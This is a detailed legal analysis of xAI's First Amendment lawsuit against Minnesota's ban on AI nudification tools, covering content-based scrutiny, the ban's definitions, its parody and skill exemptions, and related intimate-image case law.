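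No court has decided whether the ban regulates content or conduct. Judge Frank left the question open in September, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The Eighth Circuit then blocked the ban in a one-sentence order without giving reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

### xAI's argument

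According to the state, xAI argues that strict scrutiny applies because the ban restricts speech and does so based on content. Restricting speech is not enough on its own to trigger strict scrutiny, since a restriction can be content-neutral.

xAI's argument about content starts with the edits that remain lawful. A user can upload a photograph of a man on a beach and ask Grok Imagine for softer lighting or a more dramatic landscape, and the ban does not apply. If the user asks for shorter shorts, and the result realistically shows an inner thigh that the original did not, xAI may owe a penalty. The user, the tool and the photograph are the same in both cases. Only the resulting picture differs, so an enforcer has to look at the picture to know whether xAI has violated the law.

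xAI relies on three Supreme Court decisions. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a church challenged an Arizona town's code that sorted outdoor signs into 23 categories. Political signs could be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to the church's services. The Court held that the code was content-based because the rules for each sign depended on its message.

*McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) concerned a Massachusetts law that kept most people at least 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics. The Court wrote that the law would be content-based if officials had to examine what people said to decide whether they had broken it. Officials did not have to, because protesters who stood within that distance broke the law whether or not they spoke.

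*Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) was about a federal ban on robocalls to cell phones. Congress had added an exception for calls collecting debts owed to the government. The lead opinion called the exception content-based because a call asking someone to repay a government loan was legal, while one asking for a campaign donation was not.

*Barr* may be the most useful of the three to xAI because it also involved a technology. The general ban on robocalls survived because, without the exception, it applied regardless of what the caller said. A state can therefore restrict a technology without restricting content, but the restriction is harder to defend if it depends on the message the technology delivers.

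### The reply that Minnesota regulates a feature

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that the ban regulates conduct, namely whether a technical tool may have a certain feature and whether a company may let others use a tool that has it. Besides the cases on functional code, the office cites *Shamrock Hills v. Iowa* for the rule that states have latitude to regulate non-expressive conduct, even when people carry it out partly through language. The Eighth Circuit decided that case two days before the office filed its brief in August 2026.

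Minnesota defined the feature by the pictures it produces, which weakens this reply. Whether software "nudifies" a picture depends on what the original showed and what the new one shows. The same software can add a coat to a picture of a woman or remove one, and only the removal can violate the ban. By contrast, a law requiring every image generator to verify its users' ages would apply regardless of what they asked for.

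In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a federal law against creating, selling or possessing depictions of animal cruelty for commercial gain. The Court treated the law as content-based, even though creating and selling are activities, because it applied to a picture only if the picture showed someone harming an animal. Minnesota penalizes the supplier of a tool rather than the person who makes the picture, but the penalty still depends on what the picture shows.

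In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government argued that a ban on giving material support to terrorist groups regulated conduct. The Court upheld the ban but applied a demanding test, because the challengers' planned conduct, giving such groups legal training and advice, consisted of communicating. This reasoning helps Grok Imagine's users more than it helps xAI.

Arkansas has made a similar argument to the Eighth Circuit in defense of its law against social media algorithms and features that could lead users to suicide, drug purchases, eating disorders or addiction to the platforms. Judge Timothy Brooks blocked the law, writing that its prohibitions "clearly impose content-based restrictions on speech", and Arkansas responds that it regulates conduct, according to MediaPost's *Arkansas Petitions To Reinstate Restrictions On Social Media Algorithms*. A win for Arkansas would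 not guarantee one for Minnesota, whose conduct argument is harder to make because its law defines the forbidden feature by what a picture shows rather than by its effects on users, as Arkansas's does.

### Reading a sign and looking at a picture

Minnesota argues that even if the ban restricts speech, it is content-neutral. Its best authority is *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Austin let businesses install digital signs on their own premises but did not let billboard companies digitize signs that advertised something elsewhere. An official had to read a sign to know which rule applied, and a federal appeals court held that this alone made the distinction content-based.

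The Supreme Court disagreed, explaining that a law can require someone to evaluate speech and still be neutral, as laws on soliciting money are. An official has to hear what people say to know whether they are asking for money, but the rule can apply equally to a church, a political party and a charity. This weakens xAI's argument that the ban must be content-based because an enforcer has to look at the picture. After *City of Austin*, a court also has to ask what the enforcer is looking for, though *McCullen* may seem to support xAI's argument.

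The rule in *Austin* depended on a sign's location. A sign reading "Joe's Burgers" was on-premises at Joe's restaurant and off-premises a mile away, even with the same words. Minnesota's ban instead depends on whether an image shows a particular body part. Moving the picture to another website would not make it lawful to produce, but covering that body part would.

Minnesota could answer that its law also depends on a relationship, between the original picture and the altered one. The Attorney General's Office gives the example of a woman photographed topless on a public beach. If Grok Imagine replaces the beach with a mountain, it has not nudified her, because the original already showed her breasts. If another user starts with a photograph of her on the mountain in a swimsuit and has Grok Imagine remove the top, it has nudified her. The two finished pictures might be identical, so the ban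 can't be aimed simply at pictures of breasts.

This is a better argument than the claim that Grok Imagine is merely a tool, but it probably fails. Austin's rule applied to signs on any subject, whereas Minnesota's ban compares the original picture with the new one only for intimate parts. The ban does not apply when software adds a cigarette, a swastika tattoo or a black eye to a woman's picture. The Court also warned in *City of Austin* that a government cannot avoid strict scrutiny by replacing an obvious subject-matter distinction with one based on "function or purpose" that has the same result. A ban on a "nudification feature" comes close to doing that.

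The office also argues that the ban treats nudified images of politicians and pop stars alike. That shows Minnesota is not favoring a viewpoint, which makes the ban less troubling than a law protecting only politicians. But *Reed* held that a law aimed at a particular subject is content-based even if it treats every opinion on that subject equally.

Finally, the office says xAI looks at content from "too high a level of generality", because landscapes and soft lighting are no more inherently expressive than nudity. By that reasoning, a state could ban pictures of mountains and call the ban content-neutral. A picture of a mountain may be expressive even though the mountain itself is not, and deciding which objects people may depict is a choice about content. The ban is therefore probably content-based on its face, although Minnesota has a serious argument under *City of Austin* that it is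 not.

### Can a good purpose make the ban neutral?

Minnesota's other main reply is that it wants to prevent harm, not suppress ideas. It quotes *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), in which the Supreme Court called the government's purpose "the controlling consideration". New York had required performers at a bandshell in Central Park to use the city's sound equipment and technician. The Court found the rule content-neutral because the city wanted to control noise and did not care what anyone played.

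*Reed* greatly limited the use of that sentence. The town of Gilbert also said it had nothing against the church's message, and the Court held that a good motive cannot save a law that is content-based on its face. Purpose still matters for a law that is neutral on its face, because an aim of suppressing ideas can make it content-based. New York's rule covered every concert, so the Court in *Ward* could turn directly to the city's motives. Minnesota first has to show that its definition of "nudify" is neutral.

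Booksellers, publishers and press photographers made the same point about Minnesota's law against sharing private sexual images. They argued that the law's purpose of protecting privacy was "irrelevant", according to Media Coalition's *Minnesota v. Casillas*. But that purpose is irrelevant only to which test a court applies. Protecting privacy may still be a very good reason to uphold a law under that test.

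#### Secondary effects

The Supreme Court has given purpose more weight in cases about adult businesses. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), it upheld a rule that kept adult cinemas at least 1,000 feet from homes, schools, parks and churches. The rule depended on what films a cinema showed, but the Court treated it as content-neutral because the city was worried about the cinemas' effects on nearby crime and property values, which lawyers call "secondary effects".

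The Attorney General's Office cites later cases in this line, including *SOB, Inc. v. County of Benton* (2003), in which the Eighth Circuit said that a local government can ban live nude dancing without regulating content if it is trying to prevent such effects. The office's claim that nudity is not inherently expressive comes from two other nude-dancing cases, *Barnes v. Glen Theatre* (1991) and *City of Erie v. Pap's A.M.* (2000). The bans in those cases applied to anyone naked in public, including people who were not dancing or expressing anything, while Minnesota's ban applies only to images.

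The secondary-effects doctrine fits Minnesota's ban poorly because the harm comes from what the image shows. A cinema could show the same film in another part of town without lowering house prices near a school, but a fake nude of a colleague humiliates her wherever the computer is. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court said the easier test for secondary effects does not apply to content-based laws aimed at the primary effects of protected speech.

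Minnesota could argue that the ban targets a secondary effect of the images. Courts have usually refused to count an audience's reaction as a secondary effect, as in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), which concerned signs critical of foreign governments outside their embassies. But Minnesota says a woman shown in a fake nude is injured the moment Grok Imagine makes the picture, even before she learns of it. On that view, the harm does not depend on persuading or offending a viewer. It still depends on what the picture shows, because she would not suffer that injury if the software had changed only her hat. A court would have to extend the doctrine considerably to call that a secondary effect.

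#### Speech the state may ban anyway

The office also cites *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), which allows states to draw some content-based distinctions within a class of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. For example, a state can punish threats of violence against the president without punishing every other threat, but it cannot punish only those that mention the president's policies.

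*R.A.V.* would help Minnesota a great deal if the state had banned only tools that make CSAM, but the ban also covers tools that make realistic, non-obscene nudes of adults and even pictures without nudity. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *State v. Casillas* (2020), where the state argued that much of the speech covered by its intimate-image law was unprotected. The court said that a law escapes First Amendment review only if all the speech it covers is unprotected.

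In *R.A.V.*, the Supreme Court struck down a St. Paul, Minnesota, ordinance banning symbols, such as burning crosses, that would arouse anger or alarm on the basis of race, religion or gender. The Court rejected the city's argument that, by protecting victims of bias, the ordinance addressed only secondary effects.

### What state high courts chose for intimate images

The closest existing laws are those against sharing real intimate images without consent. State high courts have disagreed about whether these laws are content-based.

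In *Casillas*, the state argued that its law was a content-neutral rule about time, place and manner, and the defendant argued that it was content-based. The Minnesota Supreme Court left the question open because it found that the law passed strict scrutiny anyway. Attorney General Ellison was on the state's side in that case, and his office now makes a similar argument about nudification, but the ruling does not support it.

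The Illinois Supreme Court's decision in *People v. Austin* (2019) helps Minnesota more. Bethany Austin found nude photographs of a neighbor among messages between the neighbor and Austin's fiancé. After he told friends and family that the relationship had ended because Austin was crazy and would not cook or clean, she sent them a letter explaining her side and enclosed the photographs. Illinois charged her with sharing private sexual images. The court ruled 5–2 that the law was content-neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that sharing the same picture would have been lawful with the neighbor's consent, so the law regulated how a person obtained and shared the picture, not what it showed.

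The Cato Institute criticized that reasoning in *Austin v. Illinois* (2020), a brief asking the US Supreme Court to take the case. Cato argued that the Illinois court had used the wrong test despite concluding that the law distinguished between types of speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Indiana's high court reached the opposite conclusion about its state's law. In *State v. Katz* (2022), it called the law "plainly a content-based restriction" because it singled out images of sexual conduct, according to MTSU's *Ind. Supreme Court rules revenge porn law does not violate First Amendment*. Vermont's high court also applied strict scrutiny in *State v. VanBuren* (2019), although it called such images a "strong candidate" for exclusion from full First Amendment protection (quoted in Woodhull Foundation's *Bethany Austin v. Illinois*). Both courts upheld their states' laws.

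*When Free Speech and Privacy Collide*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, supports the Illinois approach. It argues that strict scrutiny is a poor fit for laws on intimate images because it starts with such a strong presumption against them, and it recommends following *Austin* or Justice Stephen Breyer's balancing approach. In *City of Austin*, Breyer wrote separately that content discrimination should be a rule of thumb, and that courts should ask whether a law does disproportionate harm to free speech. He noted that many ordinary laws depend on content, including those on copyright, drug labels and signs at petting zoos. His approach would suit Minnesota, but no other justice joined his opinion and he has since retired.

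Minnesota would also struggle to use the Illinois court's reasoning, because the nudification ban has no exception for consent. It applies whether a woman asks Grok Imagine for a realistic nude of herself or a stranger asks for one of her. Minnesota could instead rely on the technical-skill exemption, arguing that the law regulates method because an identical picture is lawful if someone makes it in Photoshop. But allowing another method reduces the burden on speech without making the law content-neutral. A ban on using loudspeakers to criticize the mayor, for example, is content-based even though people may still criticize the mayor without one.

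The nudification ban is a civil law, as the Attorney General's Office emphasizes, but that does not help the state. The court in *Casillas* noted that the constitutional limits on civil and criminal remedies are the same, and that the threat of heavy damages can deter speech even more than prosecution can.

### What changed in 2025

Two Supreme Court decisions from 2025 give states more room to argue for intermediate scrutiny. *TikTok v. Garland*, which Minnesota cites, concerned a federal law that would ban the video app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, then found it content-neutral. The law singled out TikTok because a foreign adversary could use the app to collect data on about 170 million Americans, not because of what they posted. The Court upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny.

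*TikTok* shows that a law can remove an entire platform for speech and still be content-neutral. But that law applied regardless of what TikTok carried, while Minnesota's ban depends on what Grok Imagine can produce. The decision therefore helps the state show that regulating a technology company need not mean regulating content, but it does not help the state defend its definition of "nudify".

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* may be more useful because the law in that case explicitly depended on sexual content. Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that states may keep such material from children, that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so, and that the burden on adults was only incidental. The three dissenters would have applied strict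 scrutiny because the law burdened adults' access to protected speech based on its content.

Minnesota could argue by analogy to *Paxton* that it is targeting CSAM and obscenity, and that the effect on other pictures is incidental. The analogy fails because Texas lets adults who prove their age see everything on the website, whereas an adult in Minnesota cannot obtain a realistic nude from Grok Imagine even by proving their age, their identity or the consent of the person depicted. The ban also covers many pictures of adults that the state has no established power to forbid, while Texas was keeping minors from material they had no right to see. *Paxton* makes it less certain that a law about sexual content will face strict scrutiny, but a court would have to extend the decision to cover Minnesota's ban.

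Even if the ban is found to be content neutral, it could still fail intermediate scrutiny, as Massachusetts's buffer zones did in *McCullen*. The Court accepted that the zones were neutral but struck them down because the state had not shown that measures burdening less speech would fail. It was also concerned that no other state had a similar law. In *Casillas*, the Minnesota Supreme Court could answer that concern by noting that 46 other states had laws against sharing intimate images. Minnesota's nudification ban was the first in the country, so the state cannot give the same answer here.

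## Which images the ban covers

Despite its name, the nudification ban does not require a picture to be nude or sexual, and its text never mentions artificial intelligence. The definition and the skill exemption together make a checklist of four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. an identifiable individual
2. an intimate part that the original did not show
3. enough realism for a reasonable person to believe the part is theirs
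4. a service that does not require substantial skill from its user

The first condition is easy to meet. People count as identifiable if they can recognize themselves, so the ban may still cover an image with the woman's face cropped out. Lawmakers added this rule late. The version of *H. F. No. 1606* (2026) that came out of the first House committee in March used the phrase "identifiable individual" without explaining it.

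The second condition is hard to apply when the user hasn't uploaded a photograph to serve as the original. A user can, for example, type a senator's name and describe a scene. The ban is evidently meant to cover the resulting images, since it applies to generated pictures as well as altered ones. Perhaps any photograph of the senator in a suit will serve as the original. But if newspapers have also published a photograph of him shirtless on holiday, the text gives no way to choose between the two.

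### The complaint's three pictures

xAI's complaint uses three pictures of politicians to show how far the ban reaches. The best known is an AI-generated image that President Trump posted of himself, the vice president, several cabinet members and a woman in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. The complaint counts an intimate part, the breast, for at least the president, the vice president, the interior secretary and the woman, and "arguably" for the secretary of state as well, according to Griffith (2026), in *Elon Musk's AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification ban*.

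Whether the ban covers an image of a shirtless man depends on whether a man's chest is a breast. The definition refers to the breast "of a human being" and does not distinguish between men and women. The US Justice Department shares xAI's concern. In a statement filed in the case in August, which took no side on the injunction, it argued that Minnesota's law could cover an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool and that federal law would not, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. The woman is a weaker example because Griffith describes her as unknown, and if the software invented her, she is not an identifiable individual. She is also wearing a bathing suit, so xAI has to assume that a picture can "depict" a partly covered breast.

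The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies in its brief that xAI is "wrong about the statute's application to those images". It does not say at that point which condition the images fail to meet, but it later argues that the realism test excludes satire.

That argument is strongest for the complaint's picture of two governors as sumo wrestlers. A sumo wrestler's belt leaves the buttocks and thighs bare, so xAI does not need to show that a man's chest counts as a breast. But if the software gave the governors sumo wrestlers' bodies, no reasonable person would think the bodies were the governors' own, and the ban would not apply.

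The third picture, which the state's brief does not discuss, shows President Trump in a street scene in China. The setting alone does not determine whether the ban covers it. If his clothes cover his chest and thighs, the picture fails the second condition and the ban does not apply. If they do not, the picture could be a better example for xAI than the sumo match, because a president in a street is more believable than a governor in a wrestling ring.

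### Does the realism test exempt parody?

On 31 July, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office wrote in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026) that the ban "implicitly exempts" parody and satire. By 14 August, the state had taken a firmer position, arguing that the ban "fully exempts" them.

Both briefs rely on *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a defamation case in which the Supreme Court described parody as something nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts. The Court took that idea from *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). *Hustler* had printed a fake liquor advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled having sex with his mother in an outhouse. A jury found that no reasonable reader would take this as fact, and the Supreme Court threw out the damages Falwell had won for emotional distress. The state argues that parody is by definition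 unbelievable, so a law limited to believable images cannot cover it.

xAI reads the ban as requiring only that a viewer believe the body part is real. Someone can know that the president never bathed in the Reflecting Pool and still assume that the chest in the picture is his. At the August hearing, xAI asked for an exception for parody itself and "not just unrealistic content", according to FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*. Kosseff also told MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) that the law applies to satire and parody, even of public officials.

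The ban's wording favors xAI. Its test is whether an image is "so realistic" that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part "belongs to" the individual, even if they don't believe the scene took place. The legislature could have written the test differently, as it did in Minnesota's law on election deepfakes. Under that law, an item is a deepfake if it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows someone saying or doing what they did not say or do. A viewer who recognizes the parody does not believe that. The state cites *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to the election law by a maker of parody videos, to support its reading of the nudification ban. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to block the election law but let the challenge continue.

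The state's reading would also create a loophole that it surely does not want. If an undressing app stamped "AI-generated" across every picture, a reasonable person would know that the body was fake, and the app could claim the same exemption as a cartoonist. The state could answer that only the picture counts, not the label. But a user could still ask for a convincing nude of a colleague sitting on the moon. A reasonable person would know from the setting that the picture was fake, yet it would injure the colleague about as much as one set in a bedroom.

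A court could avoid that result by looking only at the body, as the ban's wording suggests. The sumo governors would then be exempt if their bodies were obviously not their own, but the nude on the moon would not be. Whether the Reflecting Pool picture was exempt would depend on how realistically the software had drawn the president's chest, which has nothing to do with whether the picture is satire. Good parody is also often briefly believable, as *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, told the Supreme Court in a 2022 brief supporting an Ohio man whom police had arrested for parodying their department's Facebook page. The realism test therefore protects satirical images only if they are exaggerated.

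### A swimmer, a self-portrait, a patient and a classmate

Politicians are an unusual case because the First Amendment protects jokes about them so strongly. The ban also applies to pictures of private people. The two sides often agree on which of these pictures it covers, but dispute whether it should cover them.

If a user has Grok Imagine take a photograph of a man in a tracksuit and put him in a speedo, the new picture shows his inner thighs and chest, so it meets the second condition. xAI argues that a state cannot call this nudification when nobody is nude. The Attorney General's Office agrees that the ban covers the picture and defends that result. It argues in its brief that a competitive swimmer who chooses to appear in a speedo has different "dignitary interests" at stake from someone who was photographed fully dressed and put into one by software. In its view, the ban exists to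 stop software from exposing a part of the body that the person "did not themselves choose to present" in that image.

This idea of privacy is coherent, and it explains why the law compares the new picture with an original. It also leads to odd results. The edited picture of the man in the tracksuit would violate the ban even if he were a competitive swimmer and thousands of people had watched him race in the same speedo that morning.

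The ban applies even when an adult uploads a photograph of herself and asks for a realistic nude, because it has no exception for consent. She is identifiable because she recognizes herself, and the image meets the other conditions. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," xAI's lawyer Robert Dunn told Judge Frank, according to The Next Web. The state does not deny this, but responds that she can take a nude photograph instead.

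A camera cannot replace an AI image tool when a woman wants to see how a tattoo would look on her inner thigh before she gets it, or how a swimsuit would fit before she orders it. An online shop that lets customers upload a photograph and try on swimwear would be as exposed to the ban as xAI is, provided the result is realistic enough. The shop could lawfully sell her the swimsuit and show it on a model, but it could not generate a realistic image of her wearing it.

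xAI lists medical images among those the ban should have exempted. A surgeon might, for example, use software to show a patient how she could look after a breast reconstruction. If the surgeon starts from a clinical photograph of her bare chest, the ban does not apply, because the software reveals nothing that the original did not show. If the surgeon starts from an ordinary photograph of her in a sweater, the ban probably does apply. It does not cover a generic anatomical drawing, which depicts nobody in particular, or a medical illustrator's hand drawing of the patient. The state relies on the hand-drawing option, saying that the public may still create images of medical or artistic value and that the ban only rules out one technology for making them. Hand drawing might be little help to a surgeon who wants to show the patient a result during her appointment.

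If a boy uploads a prom photograph of a girl in his class and gets back a convincing picture of her naked, the picture meets every condition of the ban. Neither side thinks the First Amendment protects it if she is a minor. xAI's rules forbid making such pictures, and Grok rejected an attempt by FOX 9 to nudify a photograph around the time of the August hearing, although other sites complied. In a case like the boy's, xAI objects because it wants the law to penalize him, while Minnesota wants to be able to penalize the company whose software made the picture.

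Even a fake nude of the classmate may fall outside the ban. If the software gives her an obviously mismatched body, the picture fails the realism test, no matter how cruelly the boys in her class use it.

### A definition written for a law about touching

Most of the disputed pictures involve a chest or a thigh. Both are on the list because of a definition of "intimate parts" that Minnesota wrote for its sex-crime laws. The definition is in the Minnesota Legislature's *609.341 Definitions* (2025), a section of the criminal code that dates from 1975. It helps define "sexual contact", which includes touching someone's intimate parts with "sexual or aggressive intent", generally without their consent.

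A long list of body parts makes sense in that law. A stranger who puts his hand on a passenger's inner thigh on a bus has done something seriously wrong, even though a thigh is not a sexual organ. The intent requirement excludes a physiotherapist who touches the same thigh to treat an injury. The nudification ban borrows the list but omits the requirements of intent and lack of consent that limit it. This matters a great deal for pictures, because newspapers print photographs of runners' thighs every day.

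Two details of the borrowed text affect how far the ban extends. The definition of "intimate parts" lists what the term "includes", whereas most neighboring definitions state what a term "means", so the list may not be complete. That helps xAI's claim that the law does not adequately define the term. The state is helped by the criminal law's separate treatment of touching "the clothing covering the immediate area" of an intimate part, which suggests that the intimate part is the body itself and not the clothes over it. On that reading, a picture of someone in a sweater does not depict a breast merely because there is one underneath.

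The original Senate bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1119* (2025), used the narrower list in the 2023 deepfake law: the genitals, pubic area and anus and, for women, a partly or fully exposed nipple. Under that list, the ban would not cover the men in the Reflecting Pool, the sumo governors or the swimmer in his speedo, but it would still cover the naked classmate. At the August hearing, xAI asked for the definitions in the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the deepfake law, the second of which the Senate bill had originally used.

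Under the narrower definition, an app could have produced a realistic picture of a woman's bare buttocks, or of her topless with her hands over her nipples, without violating the ban. The women who testified would almost certainly have considered such pictures harmful. But the legislature could have covered them by adding bare buttocks and women's breasts to the shorter list, without including the inner thigh or, if a man's chest counts, men's bare chests.

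The first draft was broader in one respect. Meeting its realism test was enough, even if the body was unaltered, so read literally the draft could have covered software that only brightened a genuine nude photograph. The committee version, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1119* (2025), excluded such software by requiring images to meet both tests.

The Supreme Court considered a similar list in *Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* (1975). The Florida city had banned drive-in cinemas from showing bare buttocks, female breasts or pubic areas on any screen visible from a street, and it charged a cinema manager for showing an R-rated film. The Court struck down the ordinance. It pointed out that the ban covered the listed body parts regardless of context, so it would apply to a picture of a baby's buttocks, the nude body of a war victim or the opening of an art exhibition.

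Minnesota's list of body parts is longer than Jacksonville's and also has no exception for context. But unlike the ordinance, Minnesota's ban does not cover a genuine photograph of a war victim, because the software has not exposed anyone, or a nude of an invented person. The harm also differs. Jacksonville wanted to spare passing drivers, whom the Court expected to look away, but a woman shown in a fake nude cannot protect herself that way. *Erznoznik* therefore gives xAI good support for attacking the list of body parts, but less for attacking a ban on realistic fake nudes.

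### Why a Photoshop user may do what a Grok user may not

The skill exemption, absent from the first drafts, appeared in the House committee version of March 2026. It allows a person with the right training to make any of the pictures above. xAI complains that this favors one class of creators over another. In the example from its memorandum, a graphic designer can turn a politician into a shirtless strongman, but someone without training cannot have Grok Imagine do it.

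The state accepts this consequence. It calls the strongman picture "perfectly acceptable" if the creator avoids automatic tools, and suggests Photoshop. This seems to conflict with its claim that the ban fully exempts satire, since an exempt satirist would not need to avoid Grok Imagine.

The exemption depends on what the service requires of its users, not on what a particular user contributes. An illustrator might spend six hours refining a picture in Grok Imagine and use a good deal of artistic judgment, but xAI would still not qualify, because another user could nudify a photograph with one sentence. The same reasoning could exclude Photoshop from the exemption. If one of its text-driven features produced a realistic nude on request, Adobe would have trouble claiming that the program required any skill.

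Other services are harder to classify. Some image models are free to download but difficult to install. Once running, they can be as easy to use as Grok Imagine, and the definition concerns skill in "directing, shaping, or controlling the output", not in installing the model. A freelance artist who takes orders for fake nudes through a website is skilled, but the exemption refers to the skill "of a user", and the customer needs none. The artist may therefore be liable for nudifying a picture on a user's behalf, even without using AI.

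Drawing the line at skill makes sense as a way to limit how many fake nudes are made. RAINN estimated to legislators that one site's image editor produced 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in 11 days, far more than Photoshop artists could make in that time. But a fake nude made by hand does just as much harm to the person in it.

The same rule is hard to justify for satire. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down a Missouri city's ban on most signs at people's homes after a resident put up a small sign against the Gulf War. The city said she could use leaflets or newspaper advertisements instead. The Court replied that a yard sign is unusually cheap and convenient, and that people with little money or mobility may have no practical substitute. Similarly, people who cannot draw may have no practical substitute for an image generator.

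The Supreme Court has accepted laws that treat speakers differently when something about the regulated technology explains the difference, most recently in *TikTok v. Garland*. Minnesota can point to Grok Imagine's speed and ease of use. That rule makes sense for fake nudes, but the definition of "intimate part" extends it to images of men in swimming trunks, which is harder to justify.

### Could a court read the ban more narrowly?

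Courts sometimes save a law by reading it to cover less than its words might suggest, which is called a narrowing construction. Only Minnesota's courts can interpret this law definitively. A federal court hearing a facial challenge must consider any narrower reading that a state court or enforcement agency has put forward, but it can adopt one only if the text readily allows it.

In a footnote, the Attorney General's Office says that the meaning of "intimate part" is a question of Minnesota law, and that the federal court must take account of narrower readings the Minnesota Supreme Court has adopted or "conceivably might provide". But the office does not propose a narrower reading. In the sentence with the footnote, it in effect defends the broad one by saying that the ban covers a clothed person whom software has put in a speedo.

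Some narrower readings are plausible. A court could hold that "breast" means a woman's breast, which would exclude the men in the Reflecting Pool from the ban, although the phrase "of a human being" fits that reading poorly. It could also hold that a picture depicts an intimate part only if the part is bare. Neither reading would exclude the swimmer, whose inner thighs are bare and are on the list of intimate parts.

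A requirement that the picture be sexual would solve most of the problem, but the ban's text doesn't support one. In *State v. Plancarte* (2025), the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a woman who had bared her breasts in a parking lot, because the indecent exposure law applied only to someone who acted "lewdly". The nudification ban has no comparable term. In *Erznoznik*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to assume that a state court would narrow an ordinance whose words were so plain, and xAI can argue that "inner thigh" is just as plain.

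If the ban's meaning is unclear, the Attorney General's Office wants the federal court to ask the Minnesota Supreme Court to interpret it before the constitutional issue goes further, a step called certifying the question. Minnesota law allows this when the answer may decide an issue in the case and no existing legal authority settles the question. The office cites *Mckesson v. Doe* (2020), in which a police officer injured at a protest in Louisiana had sued the organizer. The US Supreme Court told the lower court to ask the Louisiana Supreme Court whether state law permitted the suit before deciding whether the First Amendment barred it.

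Certification can keep a law from being struck down. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), booksellers feared that a ban on displaying sexual material where children could browse it would apply to ordinary novels and health books. The US Supreme Court asked Virginia's high court whether it did. That court replied that the law covered none of the sixteen books the booksellers had submitted, and a federal appeals court then upheld the law. But a narrower reading does not always save a law. The Minnesota Supreme Court had limited St. Paul's ordinance on hateful symbols to "fighting words", which the First Amendment does not protect. In *R.A.V.*, the US Supreme Court accepted that reading but still struck down the ordinance.

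An answer from the Minnesota Supreme Court would still help xAI more than the Attorney General's assurance that parody is exempt, because anyone shown in a nudified image can sue under the ban without the Attorney General's involvement. A senator shown shirtless in a parody, for example, could sue and argue that the Attorney General had misread the law.

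## Consent, sharing and the narrower laws already in force

Under strict scrutiny, a law may restrict no more speech than its purpose requires, so a lot depends on how a court describes that purpose. If Minnesota wants to stop people from spreading fake nudes, a ban that also applies to pictures nobody spreads probably goes too far. But a law against spreading the pictures wouldn't be enough if the state wants to stop anyone from making them at all, because it applies only after they are made.

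### Which interest the state may claim

xAI accepts only the narrower purpose, and its lawsuit says the ban "extends far beyond that goal", according to Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech*.

Judge Frank took a view closer to the state's in September. He wrote that Minnesota has an interest in "curbing the generation" of photorealistic sexualized images and that xAI does not dispute this interest, according to a press release from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). But he was weighing the public interest and did not decide the First Amendment question, so xAI can still argue that the state's interest extends only to sharing. The same press release describes the statute as "banning the publication of AI-nudified images", which is closer to the law xAI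 says Minnesota should have passed.

The ban also fits the wider purpose imperfectly. If making the picture is the wrong, it is odd that the ban penalizes neither the user who asks for it nor the Photoshop expert who makes an identical one by hand. In *Brown*, where California had restricted violent video games but not violent cartoons, the Supreme Court said that such gaps can raise doubts about whether a state is really pursuing the interest it claims. Minnesota points out that xAI has not made this argument. The state could also rely on *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money and said that a state need not address every part of a problem at once.

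### Why Minnesota's law on sharing survived

*State v. Casillas* shows what a law on intimate images needs to pass strict scrutiny. Michael Casillas used his former girlfriend's login to get into her online accounts, where he found a photograph and a video of her having sex with another man. She warned him that sharing them was a crime. He sent the video to 44 people and posted it online, and the trial court sentenced him to 23 months in prison.

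The state asked the Minnesota Supreme Court to declare that "substantial invasions of privacy" have no First Amendment protection. The court refused because the state had not shown a long tradition of banning such speech. It also noted that the law covered some fairly innocent pictures, such as one of a woman breastfeeding that her husband shares against her wishes. The court still upheld the law, which helps Minnesota now because it shows that a law can pass strict scrutiny even if it covers some pictures that are far from pornographic.

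The harm that persuaded the court to uphold Minnesota's revenge porn law came from other people seeing the pictures. The opinion, as excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Minnesota Revenge Porn Law Upheld*, describes victims, many of them "deeply and permanently scarred", who were exposed to friends, family, bosses, teachers and strangers. The court said sharing takes away a person's choice about who sees their naked body. A convincing fake takes away much the same choice, but the court did not consider pictures that only their maker had seen.

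The law was also limited in ways that focused it on that harm. It applied only to someone who intentionally shared a sexual image of an identifiable person and who knew or should have known that the person did not consent and that the person expected the image to stay private. It also had seven exemptions. Casillas argued that it should also have required an intent to harm or proof of harm, but the court upheld it without either.

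The nudification ban keeps only one of these limits, the requirement that the person be identifiable. It adds a realism test, which a law about genuine photographs does not need, and an exemption for tools that require skill. *Casillas* therefore supports the state's claim that it may protect people from sexual images of themselves, but the court's reasoning depends on features that Minnesota left out of the ban.

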